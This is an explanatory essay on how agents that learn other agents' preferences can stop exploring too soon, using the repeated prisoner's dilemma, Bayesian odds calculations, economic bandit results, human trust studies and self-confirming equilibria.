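# Premature convergence in learned models of other agents' preferences

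## What it means for a model of another agent to converge too soon

An AI agent that deals repeatedly with a person or another AI system needs some idea of what the other party wants. The other party rarely states this in full, so the agent infers it from behaviour and revises the inference over time. Premature convergence happens when the agent stops revising too early. Either the inference stops changing while it is still wrong, or the agent stops checking it while checking would still be worth the effort.

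Suppose a software agent and its software partner can do each other small favours once a day. On the first day the agent offers a favour, and the partner does nothing in return because a message arrived late. The agent concludes that the partner is selfish and never makes another offer. The partner would have returned every favour it received, but it now receives none and returns none. Each day without favours seems to confirm the agent's conclusion, although a willing partner and a selfish one would behave the same way once the offers stopped.

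### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study exchanges of this kind with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more in a single round by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repetition can encourage cooperation because a player's choice in one round can affect the other's choices in later rounds.

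Four strategies are common in this game. Always cooperate and always defect are what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. In the opening case, the agent follows grim trigger, and its partner follows tit-for-tat except for one accidental move.

In the standard game, both players choose simultaneously. The favour-trading pair plays a variant with the same payoffs in which the agent moves first each day and the partner replies. This slightly changes the evidence the agent sees. With simultaneous moves, a tit-for-tat partner that defected by mistake would cooperate in the next round, in response to the agent's earlier offer, so the agent would see one piece of contrary evidence before the cooperation stopped.

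In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues observed something close to grim trigger in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They paired it for ten rounds with a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This resembles the opening case less than it seems to. The game (with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0) had a stated number of rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium choice for a player that wants only its own points. GPT-4 could also see that its partner kept cooperating, so it had plenty of evidence that the partner was willing to. And when the researchers told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it still defected in every round, so its behaviour does not require a false belief. However, GPT-4 started cooperating again when told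 that the other player can make mistakes, so perhaps its interpretation of the first defection did affect its choices. Other models of the period behaved differently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and especially forgiving of partners that defected only rarely.

Newer models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a set of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its opponent had defected. Affonso classes this pattern as grudge-holding and compares it to grim trigger. But those percentages take into account only the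 opponent's previous move, and a strict tit-for-tat player would also never cooperate right after a defection. Telling the two strategies apart requires knowing how often the model cooperates after its opponent has defected and then cooperated again.

### Predicting actions and inferring preferences

Such behaviour doesn't show what the agent believes about its partner, or whether it believes anything. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys how researchers have built such beliefs into software, and many of the methods don't represent preferences. The classic example, fictitious play, predicts the other player's actions from how often it has taken each one. This is an action model because it predicts what the other agent will do, whereas a preference model represents what the other agent values. One way to build a preference model is to assume that the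 other agent maximises some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and work out which function would make its observed choices sensible. This takes more work, but Albrecht and Stone explain that without preferences it is hard to generalise from the actions an agent has observed.

The opening case is an example of this. An action model that predicts "no favour tomorrow" is right every day for as long as the agent makes no offers. The preference model behind it, which represents the partner as selfish, is wrong, but the mistake would show only if the agent made an offer, which it no longer does. Some action models keep separate counts for each of the agent's moves, but that would not help much here because the count for "after an offer" contains a single entry, the day of the late message.

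Bayesian methods usually combine another agent's preferences and behaviour in a "type". *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type by a payoff function, which gives the agent's preferences, and a strategy, which gives the probability of each action after any history. Both parts are necessary because nobody observes preferences directly. Even a modeller who knows that an agent is selfish can't predict its actions without assuming how selfish agents act.

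### Updating, in numbers

An agent that models another agent as one of several types needs a probability for each type. The prior is a type's probability before the evidence, the likelihood is the probability of what happened if the other agent is of that type, and the posterior is the type's probability after the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for every type and rescales the results to add up to one. As a small working example, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a flight-booking assistant that considers 624 possible sets of traveller preferences. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, and after each choice of flight it shifts probability towards the sets compatible with that choice.

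With only two types the sums are easiest in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because updating then becomes addition:

$$\log\frac{P(S\mid o)}{P(R\mid o)}=\log\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}+\log\frac{P(o\mid S)}{P(o\mid R)}$$

Here S is a selfish type that always defects, R is a reciprocator that prefers mutual cooperation and plays tit-for-tat, and o is the partner's latest move. Suppose each type does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten, and the agent starts at fifty-fifty, so the log odds are 0. The agent cooperates and the partner defects. A selfish partner does that with probability 0.9 and a reciprocator with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the log odds rise by the natural logarithm of 9, to about 2.2. The odds that the partner is selfish are now nine to one, or a 90% probability. A cooperative reply would have lowered the log odds to about −2.2.

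If the agent now defects, a selfish partner defects in reply nine times in ten, and so does a reciprocator, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm, which is the amount added to the agent's log-odds, is 0. After a thousand such rounds, the agent's log-odds will still be 2.2, even if it updates correctly on every one.

The prior adds a constant to this sum, and it can matter as much as a day's evidence. An agent that gave reciprocators a prior probability of one in ten would have started at 2.2. Albrecht and colleagues found in their experiments that the choice of prior can significantly affect even long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

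The agent has to make another offer to change the log odds. This is exploration, an action that an agent takes partly for what it will reveal. Ignoring slips, the offer earns 0 nine times in ten and 3 the remaining time, while defecting would earn 1 in either case, so the expected loss is 0.7 points. The value of information is the expected gain in later payoffs from what the action reveals. If the partner turns out to be a reciprocator, which has a one in ten chance, the agent can cooperate from then on and earn 2 extra points in every later round. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 points per later round, which exceeds the loss if four or more rounds follow the offer.

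Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, report a benefit of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where exploration significantly improved the performance of an agent that learns models of its rivals. The calculations above leave out the risk that a test can change the agent under test, which Albrecht and Stone list among the field's open problems. For example, an agent might defect once to find out whether its partner ever retaliates. If the partner plays grim trigger, that defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

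### Two senses of "too soon"

With these quantities the definition becomes exact. It has two senses, which need separate names because an agent can meet one without the other.

In the error sense, a model has converged too soon when it has settled on a belief that is wrong in a way that matters. It has settled if the play that the agent will actually produce no longer changes it, and the error matters if the agent would choose differently if it knew the partner's true type. A settled model can still be uncertain. The agent above, for example, stays at 90% for ever.

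In the stopping sense, an agent has converged too soon if it stopped testing when, by its own beliefs at the time, some available test was still worth running for the information it would provide. This applies whether or not its belief about the other agent's preferences is true.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its partner is selfish, and an offer now would leave twenty rounds to follow. The agent would lose 0.7 by making the offer and gain 4 from it, so if it declines to make the offer, it has stopped too soon. If the partner is a reciprocator, the agent has also converged too soon in the error sense. If the partner is selfish, the agent's belief is right and its bad decision did no harm.

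With two rounds to follow, the same offer still loses the agent 0.7 points but gains it only 0.4, so the agent is right not to make it. Suppose the partner is nevertheless a reciprocator. The agent then earns 1 point a round when it could have earned 3, and its model stays wrong until the game ends. This is premature convergence in the error sense but not in the stopping sense. The agent had bad luck on the first day, and too little time remained to make testing the partner worthwhile.

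An outsider who knows the partner's type, such as the designer of an experiment, can check directly whether the agent is wrong about it. Checking whether the agent stopped testing too soon requires its probabilities as well as its moves, because the standard is based on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that judged the value of every test correctly given those beliefs would never stop too soon by this standard, but it could still end up wrong. The standard also depends on the quality of the agent's list of possible types. Bayesian probabilities rank the types on the list against one another, as Albrecht and Stone stress, and all of the probability can rest on a type that is almost arbitrarily incorrect. If the list omits the process that really generates the partner's behaviour (a misspecified model), the agent may also misjudge the value of its tests.

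### Cases that look similar

A model can converge quickly without converging too soon, because a few observations are often enough to identify the partner's true type when it is among the candidates. Suppose the agent makes three offers and a selfish partner refuses them all, raising the log odds that the partner is selfish to 6.6, which is odds of 729 to one. It is sensible to stop testing there, since by the same arithmetic as before, a fourth offer would be worth making only if more than 360 rounds followed.

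A belief can also stay the same because the agent has received no evidence. If the agent's operator forbids it to make offers, its log odds stay at 0. It has reached no conclusion about the partner, and its probabilities correctly represent its ignorance. But if the agent were free to make an offer and stood to gain from one, yet never did, it would have converged too soon in the stopping sense, at 50% rather than 90%.

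Under-updating, in which an agent receives evidence but fails to use it, is the hardest of these to tell from premature convergence by watching the agent, because both leave a wrong model unchanged. Qiu and colleagues had language models act as the assistant in their flight-booking task, with five rounds for each simulated traveller and three flights to choose from in each round. After every round the model learned which flight the traveller had chosen, regardless of its own recommendation, so it had no need to explore. Most of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, showed little improvement after the first round, while the exact Bayesian assistant kept improving. Extending the interaction to thirty rounds brought no meaningful improvement. Three of the smaller models did improve from round to round after the researchers trained them to imitate the Bayesian assistant's guesses.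 More exploration would hardly have helped the untrained models, since they already failed to use the evidence they were given. Conversely, more careful updating cannot help an agent whose observations add exactly 0 to its log odds each round.

Three questions follow from the definition. The first is whether a learner converges too soon even when it reasons correctly, and how much more easily it does so when its list of types is wrong or its partner is also learning. The second is how premature convergence harms two AI agents that could have cooperated, or a person whose oversight depends on the agent remaining unsure what that person wants. The third is how much of this applies to agents that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights in small steps to improve a training score. Such agents may have no explicit list of types and no probabilities that could get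 stuck.

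## How a Bayesian learner with the right hypotheses can stop exploring

A learner is best placed when its list of types includes the partner's true type and its likelihoods match how each type behaves. Evidence can still mislead such a learner, but probability theory limits how often. The learner can still converge prematurely, because it decides how much evidence to collect and can have good reasons to stop while its beliefs are wrong.

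### How often the evidence can mislead

In the earlier example, the partner is either selfish or a reciprocator, and each type slips one time in ten. The agent can summarize its evidence in a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the replies so far from a selfish partner divided by their probability from a reciprocator. The ratio starts at 1. After an offer, a defection multiplies it by 9 and a cooperative reply divides it by 9. If the partner is a reciprocator, it defects after one offer in ten, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, and the ratio's expected value does not change.

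The same is true of any true type T and any wrong type W. If $L_t$ is the ratio after t replies, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}\mid\text{history}]=L_t\sum_o P(o\mid T)\,\frac{P(o\mid W)}{P(o\mid T)}=L_t\sum_o P(o\mid W)=L_t$$

The probability of a reply under the true type appears twice, once as the frequency with which the reply really occurs and once in the denominator of the ratio. The two cancel, and the wrong type's probabilities add up to 1. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives essentially the same short proof for the posterior odds against a true hypothesis. (If the wrong type allows some reply that the true type never gives, the ratio falls on average, which only helps the agent.)

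A martingale that cannot go below zero has a limited chance of ever getting large. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one euro, plays only fair bets and cannot go into debt. If she plans to quit on reaching nine euros, her expected wealth is at least nine times her chance of getting there. Fair bets cannot raise her expected wealth above one euro, so that chance is at most one in nine, however long she plays. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's 1939 work and describes as "quite tight" in practice. In the favour game the bound is exact, provided the agent keeps making offers, because the ratio changes by a factor of exactly 9 at each step. It therefore cannot jump past nine, and if it never reaches nine it shrinks towards zero.

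The result carries over to posteriors, with any number of types on the list. By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the true type's posterior is a weighted sum of likelihood ratios,

$$\frac{1}{P_t(T)}=\sum_k\frac{P_0(k)}{P_0(T)}\,L^k_t$$

where k runs over all the types, $P_0$ is the prior and $L^k_t$ is the ratio of type k to the true type. Each ratio is a martingale, so the sum is one too, and it starts at $1/P_0(T)$. For the posterior to fall to a fraction c of the prior, this inverse has to grow by a factor of 1/c, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever does so is at most c. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a bound on the true theory's posterior in this way, as a step towards bounding the probability that an AI agent's action does harm.

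An agent that starts with 50% on the true type, for example, has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 0.5% and at most a 20% chance of ever dropping to 10%. In the favour game, the actual chance of dropping to 10% is one in nine, or about 11%. The posterior bound is looser than the bound on the ratio because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its inverse cannot fall below 1, whereas the gambler's wealth can fall almost to zero.

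None of this requires the agent to choose its actions well. After a defection by the agent, both types reply in the same way and the multiplier is always 1. After an offer it is 9 or 1/9, with an average of 1. Any rule for choosing between the two on the basis of what has happened so far leaves the average at 1. The economists Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, make the corresponding point about beliefs as the agent itself sees them: whatever action it takes, the belief it expects to hold tomorrow is the one it holds today. An agent therefore can't choose tests that it expects to push its beliefs in a particular direction. (The cancellation does depend on correct likelihoods, and it fails if the partner slips more often than the agent assumes.)

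Correct Bayesian beliefs don't become confident too quickly on average. One offer to a real reciprocator raises the agent's belief in reciprocity from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, because the belief rises to 0.9 nine times in ten and falls to 0.1 otherwise. But the bound only limits how far the true type's probability can fall, so an agent that never makes an offer satisfies it without learning anything.

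*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses Doob's 1949 consistency theorem to show that the posterior on the true theory goes to 1 with probability one. This result assumes that data arrive independently from a fixed source, whatever the learner does. The favour-trading agent has no such source, because it gets informative replies only on days when it makes an offer.

### An agent that stops after one bad reply

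The favour game shows what can go wrong, this time with the partner's slips counted in the payoffs. The numbers are calculated directly, not taken from a published study. Each day the agent moves first and the partner reacts only to that day's move, so only the agent's belief carries over to the next day.

If the agent defects, either type of partner cooperates one time in ten, so the agent earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average and learns nothing about which type it faces. If it cooperates, it earns an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 against a reciprocator and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 against a selfish partner.

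Let p be the agent's probability that its partner is a reciprocator. A myopic agent, one that considers only today's points, cooperates if 2.7p + 0.3(1 − p) is more than 1.4. That requires p to be above 1.1/2.4, or about 0.458. An agent with a prior of 0.5 therefore cooperates on the first day. If the partner also cooperates, p rises to 0.9 and the agent keeps cooperating. If the partner defects, p falls to 0.1 and stays there, because the agent never cooperates again.

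The agent can also stop after the first day, because it stops as soon as defections outnumber cooperative replies. With a true reciprocator, the probability that this ever happens is one in nine, the same figure that Ville's inequality gave. Most of that risk falls on the first day, when the chance of a defection is one in ten. If the first reply is cooperative, the agent stops only if later defections outnumber later cooperative replies by two.

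An agent stuck in this way is not overconfident. If 900 such agents have reciprocating partners and 900 have selfish ones, on average 100 of the first group get stuck, and all of the second group eventually stop making offers too. These 1,000 agents each give their partner a 10% chance of being a reciprocator, and exactly 10% of the partners are, so their probabilities are well calibrated. Yet the 100 with reciprocating partners will keep earning 1.4 points a day when they could earn 2.7.

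All the lasting mistakes are also cases where an agent wrongly distrusts a reciprocator. Such an agent stops making offers, so it never gets the responses that would correct it. An agent that wrongly trusts a selfish partner does keep making offers, but refusals lead it to stop after 1.25 offers on average.

The prior also matters. If the same myopic agent had started by giving reciprocators a one in ten chance, it would never have made an offer, and it would have gotten stuck every time it met a reciprocator. Its belief would never have fallen, so the martingale bound on such falls would not have limited how often it got stuck.

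### What patience changes

A patient agent makes fewer mistakes of this kind than a myopic agent, which ignores the value of information. Economists usually describe patience by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which makes a point tomorrow worth d points today. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the exchange continues for another day. The agent can then expect the exchange to last ten days if d = 0.9 and a hundred days if d = 0.99.

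We can find when a patient agent should give up by comparing two plans. One is to defect forever, starting today. The other is to make offers until defections outnumber cooperative replies by one, counting from today, and then defect forever. Each day of offers gains 1.3 points against a reciprocator (2.7 instead of 1.4) and loses 1.1 against a selfish partner (0.3 instead of 1.4). The comparison also depends on how long the offers will last.

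Let $f_R$ be the expected discount on the day when the agent stops, if the partner is a reciprocator. In other words, it is the average of d raised to the number of offers made, counting 0 if the agent never stops. With probability 0.1 the first reply is a defection and the agent stops after one offer. With probability 0.9 the first reply is cooperative, and the agent then has two steps to fall instead of one, which contributes $f_R^2$. The same reasoning applies to $f_S$, for a selfish partner, with the probabilities swapped:

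$$f_R=d\,(0.1+0.9f_R^2),\qquad f_S=d\,(0.9+0.1f_S^2)$$

Each equation has two solutions. The smaller is the right one, because the larger exceeds 1 and no average discount can do that. The offers are then worth $1.3(1-f_R)/(1-d)$ against a reciprocator and cost $1.1(1-f_S)/(1-d)$ against a selfish partner. The agent is indifferent when the two balance, weighted by its belief:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1.1\,(1-f_S)}{1.3\,(1-f_R)}$$

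The agent should stop when p is below this threshold. When d = 0, both f terms vanish and the formula reduces to the myopic threshold of 0.458. The threshold is much lower for more patient agents.

| Discount factor | Stops making offers below | Belief when it stops, from a prior of 0.5 | Chance of getting stuck with a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.458 | 0.1 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 1 in 9 |
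| 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0117 | 0.0014 | 1 in 729 |
| 0.999 | 0.0012 | 0.00015 | 1 in 6,561 |

In the second row, an agent that expects ten days of exchange gives up after one bad reply, just like an agent that cares only about today. At a belief of 0.1, an offer earns 0.54 points on average, 0.86 less than defecting. The partner will cooperate with probability 0.18, which includes slips by a selfish partner as well as genuine cooperation by a reciprocator. That reply would bring the belief back to 0.5, where the prospect of further offers is worth 5.2 points more than defecting forever. The value of the information is therefore 0.9 × 0.18 × 5.2, or about 0.84 points. This is 0.02 less than the agent would lose by making the offer, so it stops. It would make a second offer if its discount factor were 0.902. At 0.95, the information is worth about 1.98 points, more than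 twice the 0.86-point loss.

Since each reply changes the odds by a factor of 9, the chance of getting stuck changes in jumps as d varies. At d = 0.95, the agent continues when it is one step down and stops at two. The chance that a reciprocator ever puts it two steps down is 1/81. At d = 0.99, it stops at three steps down. For longer exchanges, the agent gives up at odds of roughly 1.2 × (1 − d), so if the exchange lasts ten times as long, it gives up at odds about ten times lower.

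Patience lowers the threshold, but never to zero. Even if a single offer could settle the question permanently, it could gain at most 1.3/(1 − d) points, and only if the partner is a reciprocator. Against a selfish partner, it loses 1.1 points. So for any discount factor d below 1, the offer isn't worth making once the agent's belief that the partner is a reciprocator is low enough, and a finite run of slips can lower it that far.

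A myopic agent that gives up with a hundred days left has therefore converged too soon in the stopping sense. A patient agent that uses the correct threshold converges too soon only in the error sense, when it gives up on a reciprocator, which is rare.

A designer could remove the remaining error by making the agent test its partner forever at longer and longer intervals, say on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. A reciprocator would then have endless chances to show that it reciprocates, and the agent's belief would converge on the truth. But these tests are wasteful by the agent's own standard, because most partners that have refused several offers really are selfish, and the points lost on them outweigh the gain from the rare reciprocator.

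### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists have known since Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) that an agent can be right to stop learning. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates the player does not know. A shop choosing between two prices faces much the same problem, and Rothschild showed that even a shop that follows the optimal strategy can settle permanently on the less profitable price. The favour game is a bandit in which the agent already knows the payout of one lever (defection, at 1.4 points) and has to decide how long to keep trying the other.

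Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, gave a general analysis of an agent that can give up reward now for information that might raise its rewards later. Under broad conditions, the agent's beliefs converge. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in some cases and incomplete learning in others, where beliefs stop changing before they reach the truth because the results of the agent's chosen actions no longer help it tell the hypotheses apart.

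In the favour game the agent stops exploring abruptly, because it can make only a whole offer or none. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found that an agent can also stop more gradually. As Loertscher and McLennan describe that result, the agent has two hypotheses and a continuous range of actions, one of which produces the same outcomes under both hypotheses. Suppose, for example, that a seller has two theories about demand, and both predict the same sales at a price of 10. As long as the seller charges 10, they can't tell from the sales which theory is right. If 10 is also the best price at a certain level of uncertainty between the theories, a seller who reaches that level will keep charging 10 and never find out.

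A seller whose belief is close to this critical value charges close to 10, so learns little from each sale. In McLennan's result, the seller's price experiments can be so small that the belief never crosses the critical value, however many sales the seller observes. If the truth lies on the other side, the seller never learns it. This can happen even when the seller cares about the future and prices optimally.

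Loertscher and McLennan extend the result to any number of hypotheses, and their explanation doesn't require an impassable barrier. Near the critical belief, each observation changes the distance to it by a random proportion. Suppose the distance is equally likely to grow or shrink by half. On average it stays the same, but one increase followed by one decrease leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original distance, so over many observations it tends towards zero. The agent's actions become less and less informative, and its belief approaches the critical value without reaching it. The seller never decides to stop learning, which would make this kind of convergence harder to notice than the favour-trader's.

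Their proof that an optimal agent can fall into such a trap covers only agents that discount the future heavily, with discount factors close to zero. This result is weaker than the one for the favour game, where some risk remains at every discount factor below 1. The difference comes from the payoff an agent gives up by making an offer. Loertscher and McLennan observe that when actions are discrete, as in bandit problems, a single experiment can require giving up some minimum payoff, however uncertain the agent is.

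An agent can sometimes keep exploring for longer by using a smaller test. If the partner's response to a favour a tenth the size were just as revealing, the agent could learn what it needed at a tenth of the loss, and it would give up much later. However, Loertscher and McLennan note that when the uninformative action lies at the edge of the possible range, as "no favour at all" does, the loss and the information typically both grow in proportion to how far the agent moves from that action. For example, a partner might return a trivial favour out of politeness but not return a large one, so the small test would tell the agent little about what it wants to know.

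The trap arises in all these models because the same action earns points and produces evidence. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, study a decision-maker for whom the two are separate. Each period, the decision-maker receives a fixed number of observations to divide among several sources, and its other actions don't affect what it sees. In their main setting, it keeps sampling every source indefinitely and learns the truth. They contrast this with learning by experimentation, where the value of exploring eventually becomes negligible compared with the value of acting on current beliefs. They also cite a result from Easley and Kiefer's paper and later work that if only one action maximises the immediate payoff at the belief where learning ends, a patient agent ends up taking that action too. In the favour game, patient and myopic agents therefore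 behave alike once they have given up, although the patient agent needs more evidence before giving up.

Learning that depends on the agent's actions can also be safe if the best action is sometimes informative. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, prove this for Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. They require that the agent keep returning to some situation where the best action is informative, whichever hypothesis is true. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who can observe demand only while goods are in stock. An empty shelf earns nothing, so restocking is best whether demand is high or low, and the shopkeeper then sees what customers buy. Under this condition and some technical ones, the probability that the agent assigns to wrong hypotheses shrinks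 exponentially in expectation.

The favour game doesn't meet Gimelfarb and Kim's condition, because the best reply to a selfish partner is to defect, and defecting reveals nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't prove that Thompson sampling gets stuck in the game. If the agent's job regularly required it to hand work to its partner for some other reason, it would see how the partner treats an offer even in periods when it expected the partner to be selfish.

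### One-sided feedback about trust

People face the same problem when they decide whether to trust strangers. Denrell (2005) notes in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* that people tend to seek out those they like and avoid those they don't. A good first impression therefore leads to more meetings that might correct it, and a bad one to fewer. As a result, negative first impressions are more stable than positive ones, even when people interpret what they see without bias. The error runs in one direction, as it does in the 1,800 pairs.

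Denrell's account also predicts that a negative impression is more likely to change when people meet often whether they want to or not, as neighbours and close colleagues do. This could explain why people rate those near them more favourably, and it offers an alternative explanation for negative views of outsiders. The argument is theoretical. It shows that selective contact could produce these patterns, but does not establish how much it contributes to them.

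Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, varied the feedback that participants received. According to Dean's summary of the study, *The Trust Gap*, each of the 120 participants had €7.50, which they could keep or hand to another person. If the other person cooperated, the pot grew to €30 and the participant got half. Participants watched 56 short videos of possible partners and decided whether to trust each one. Some learned a person's choice only if they had trusted that person, which is the favour-trading agent's position, while others learned it every time.

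Participants expected 52% of the people in the videos to honour their trust, but 80% did. Those who received feedback every time raised their estimate to 71%, still nine points too low, and handed over the money in 70.1% of cases. Those who received one-sided feedback or none remained more cynical. Paying participants for accurate estimates made no difference to the overall pessimism, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain it. The experiment supports the idea that missing evidence sustains the pessimism, but it doesn't show that missing evidence created it, because participants arrived with years of their own experience.

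People, however, trust strangers more often than a calculating agent with the same beliefs and attitude to risk would. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, discusses two earlier studies in which a participant could give $5 to a stranger, who then received $20 and could return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in the first study and 59% in the second, while the real figures were 79% and 90%. Participants also said what chance of winning they would need before gambling $5 to win $10 in a lottery, and the average answers were 62% and 75%. Judging by each person's own two answers, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did so in the first study and 56% in the second.

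Dunning and colleagues attribute the extra trust mainly to a social norm, under which people feel they ought to trust a stranger and are reluctant to imply that the stranger is dishonest. The effect is still similar to exploration, because someone who trusts more often than their beliefs justify also finds out more often that those beliefs were too pessimistic.

The extra trust depended on how people saw the situation. In two further studies, with 121 and 97 students, the researchers presented the same payoffs both as a trust game, in which the participant moved first, and as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players moved simultaneously. In the trust game, 63% and 56% of the students trusted their partner, but only 31% and 36% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, no more than their expectations and attitude to risk would justify. Students who saw the exchange as a prisoner's dilemma behaved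 more like the calculating agent, and fewer of them would have learned that their partner was willing to cooperate if feedback had come only after they cooperated themselves.

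## When both agents are learning

So far only one of the two agents has been learning. If the partner learns too, the agent's moves change the partner's beliefs and, through them, its behaviour. An agent that expects its partner to keep behaving as it has in the past can therefore be wrong even after observing it for a long time.

Bayesian agents can avoid this problem by learning the partner's strategy instead of its average behaviour. A strategy specifies what the partner would do after every possible history, so it can include changes of mind. If a partner starts with some prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action for its current beliefs, it follows a single strategy throughout, even as its behaviour varies. But that strategy depends on the partner's beliefs about the agent, whose own strategy depends on its beliefs about the partner.

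### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which learners of this kind come to predict each other. Their players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player updates its beliefs about the other's strategy and plays a best response, a strategy that maximizes its expected discounted payoff under those beliefs. This calculation includes the value of information, so a player never stops testing too soon by its own standard. The result also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually follows.

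Under these premises, each player's predictions become accurate along the path of play, meaning for the moves that the players actually go on to make. Play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. (Strictly, it approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε. This holds for any ε if the game goes on long enough.)

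The predictions improve quickly if the prior on the truth isn't tiny. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the total error over the whole game. The error in each round is the expected logarithm of the ratio between a move's true probability and its predicted probability. However long the game lasts, these errors add up on average to at most the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the truth. For a prior of 1%, that is 4.6. A round in which the agent gives 50% to a move that is certain to happen adds 0.69, so on average no more than seven such rounds can occur.

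Players who make accurate predictions along the path of play can still be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in their setting, such mistakes do not lead to patterns of play that no Nash equilibrium would produce. With two players, suppose we change only each player's replies to moves that the other never makes, so that these replies match what the other expects. The players still make the same moves, and each now has correct beliefs about the other's replies. The new pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

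### Permanent mutual defection

This leaves room for two willing partners to defect forever. Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both start by defecting, and each thinks that the other will probably defect whatever it does. In fact, each would begin to cooperate in the round after the other first cooperated. It would then continue until the other betrayed it, and after that it would defect for good. (An agent might do this if it took an unexpected cooperative move as strong evidence of goodwill.)

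To discover this, an agent has to cooperate twice, once to prompt its partner and once more so as not to betray a partner that responds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 1.9 points if the partner never responds. If the partner does respond, the agent loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in every later round, for a net gain of 17. The attempt is worth making only if the agent thinks its partner has more than about a 10% chance of responding.

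If both agents think there is only a 5% chance that the other would reciprocate cooperation, neither tries cooperating. Each then sees the other defect in every round, which would happen whether or not the other was willing to reciprocate, so the 5% never changes. The agents satisfy all of Kalai and Lehrer's premises, including the grain of truth, because 5% is more than zero. They predict each other perfectly from the first round, yet they earn 1 point a round when they could earn 3.

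Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a term Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in a 1993 paper of that name. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes when all players follow their strategies. A player's beliefs about moves nobody makes may be false. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because each strategy must be a best response to what the other player would actually do, including after a deviation.

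The two agents have converged too soon in the error sense but, at 5%, not in the stopping sense. An outside observer could not tell from their moves whether they are selfish or only distrustful.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to satisfy

Assigning positive probability to the partner's real strategy is harder than it sounds because that strategy is itself a best response to a list of strategies, and it may not be on the agent's list.

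*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where both agents have a grain of truth. Each agent has a prior over a list of strategies. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The fixed round can be the first one, which gives always defect, or it can never come, which gives grim trigger. Whatever prior an agent has over this list, its best response is to cooperate until an early defection by the other player becomes too likely, and then to defect. That strategy is also on the list, so two such agents have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever.

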